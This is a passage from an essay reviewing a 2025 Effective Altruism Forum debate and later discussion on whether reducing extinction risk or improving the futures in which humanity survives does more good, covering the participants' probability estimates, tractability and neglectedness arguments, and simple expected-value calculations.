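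So a planner who says that realism, or broad convergence, raises the stakes should be able to say which method she is using. If she can't, she could check whether her choice holds under several. If she gives each theory's best outcome the same weight, she is back to the ordinary average, and survival keeps a good part of its value but doesn't dominate.

### How opinion has moved

MacAskill now sees good arguments against thinking that the value of a surviving future (K) is close to zero, and has raised his estimate from under 1% to between 5% and 10%. This makes survival more valuable, but not by enough to change his view that improving surviving futures is the larger problem. With S at 0.8 and K at 1%, removing every shortfall in surviving futures would gain about 400 times as much as removing every risk to survival. With K between 5% and 10%, the ratio falls to between 76 and 36.

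Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, debated the question from 17 to 23 March 2025. They placed themselves on a scale according to whether they thought the next available person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction or by improving the futures in which we survive. The organisers' round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote only as an image. The voters were self-selected, so their reasons are better evidence than the vote totals would be.

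Much of the disagreement was about what people can achieve. A user named Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, agreed about tractability and was also uncomfortable shaping the future beyond making sure it exists. He reasoned that visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today, whereas most moral views recommend preventing extinction. Another user replied that this argument defeats itself, because it suggests the future will be bad and not worth saving. That doesn't follow, because if people's judgements about the future are unreliable, they may be wrong to dislike what it brings. Tremlett's worry is then a reason to favour reflection as well as survival.

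In the symposium, MacAskill answered the worry about tractability by arguing that neglectedness matters more, because people are willing to pay far more to avoid extinction than to improve the futures in which they survive. The United States government values a statistical life at about $10 million. By that standard, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all, whereas hardly anyone has even a latent interest in making good use of other star systems. Tremlett objected that officials use the figure to choose between small safety investments, and that it is of little use for thinking about extinction. But even if the figure is a hundred times too high for this purpose, Americans would still pay more than $10 billion.

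It's also hard to be sure that a field is intractable before anyone has worked on it. MacAskill was once very sceptical about work on AI takeover, and says that years of research and new organisations proved him wrong. This is encouraging, though people tend to remember the neglected fields that succeeded more than those that failed.

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a different doubt. Extinction is permanent, but changes to values and institutions may fade unless some event locks them in. He asked whether the case for better futures depends on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, and that many changes would last because they would influence a later lock-in. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely. Tyler John, who advises philanthropists, offered a view he called cynical and oversimplified,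 that improving the long-term future is just a long-term power grab by people with certain values. If he is right, the case against power-seeking also applies to much of this work, but not to work that helps people reflect without deciding the result.

The debate also showed that much depends on what counts as extinction. Its official statement was about all intelligent life from Earth, so a world run by AI could count as survival. According to *Existential Choices Debate Week*, MacAskill suggested separating four aims: ensuring that such life has any future, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. Someone who believes in broad convergence has most reason to work on the first aim, while someone who believes in human convergence has more reason to work on the last.

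Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in the official sense at much less than 1% this century. MacAskill guessed 1% to 5% for an event that would eventually lead to extinction, such as the loss of humans and most other mammals with no intelligent species evolving afterwards. In a later reply to Hutchinson, he put the chance of a similar event below 1%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put extinction at about 90% without an enforced moratorium. His reasons are that he expects misaligned AI to destroy the biosphere and doubts that the AI would matter morally.

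If the total risk is 1%, 10,000 people who removed all of it would each add one in a million to the chance of survival, a tenth of what the calculation about power-seeking requires. They could still meet the requirement if together they raised the value of surviving futures from 10% to about 11%.

Other participants doubted that the choice was real. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought that a lot of work affects both survival and the quality of the future, and Peter Wildeford thought that much policy work on global catastrophes covers many dangers short of extinction. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva went further and saw no clear benefit in settling the question, because few projects fall predictably on one side. This is true of much AI governance work, but the answer matters for some projects. In the symposium, the user OscarD suggested that if preventing extinction is less important, asteroid defence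 looks worse and work on the rights of digital minds looks better.

In April 2026, Moorhouse answered questions in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, where readers were asking what aiming for the best futures would involve. He described several coherent ways to be confident about the future. You might value whatever is truly valuable and trust future people to converge on it, or expect them to reflect much as you would. You might care mainly about what happens near you and expect people elsewhere to avoid anything repugnant. Or you might want something that other people can easily provide, and expect to get it by trade. He thinks these views are less secure than they appear, but "not totally doomed".

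He also warned of a "missing mood" in how he and MacAskill measure value. A future that scores one in 100,000 on their scale could contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than people have ever known, even though the score makes it sound barren. It scores low only because something vastly better was possible. For someone who judges the future by how much it improves on the present, survival may therefore be worth much more than the model implies.

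Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. One reader questioned whether anyone should aim for such a narrow target when, by the series' own analysis, civilisation will probably miss it. The reader would rather improve the ship, so that society reliably drifts towards better waters even if it never reaches the island. Which is better depends on the chance of reaching the island and the value of missing it. Suppose improving the ship would reliably achieve 10% of the value of the best future. If missing the island would achieve nothing, aiming for it is better only if the chance of arriving is above 10%. If a near miss would still achieve 5%, the chance only needs to be above about 5.3%.
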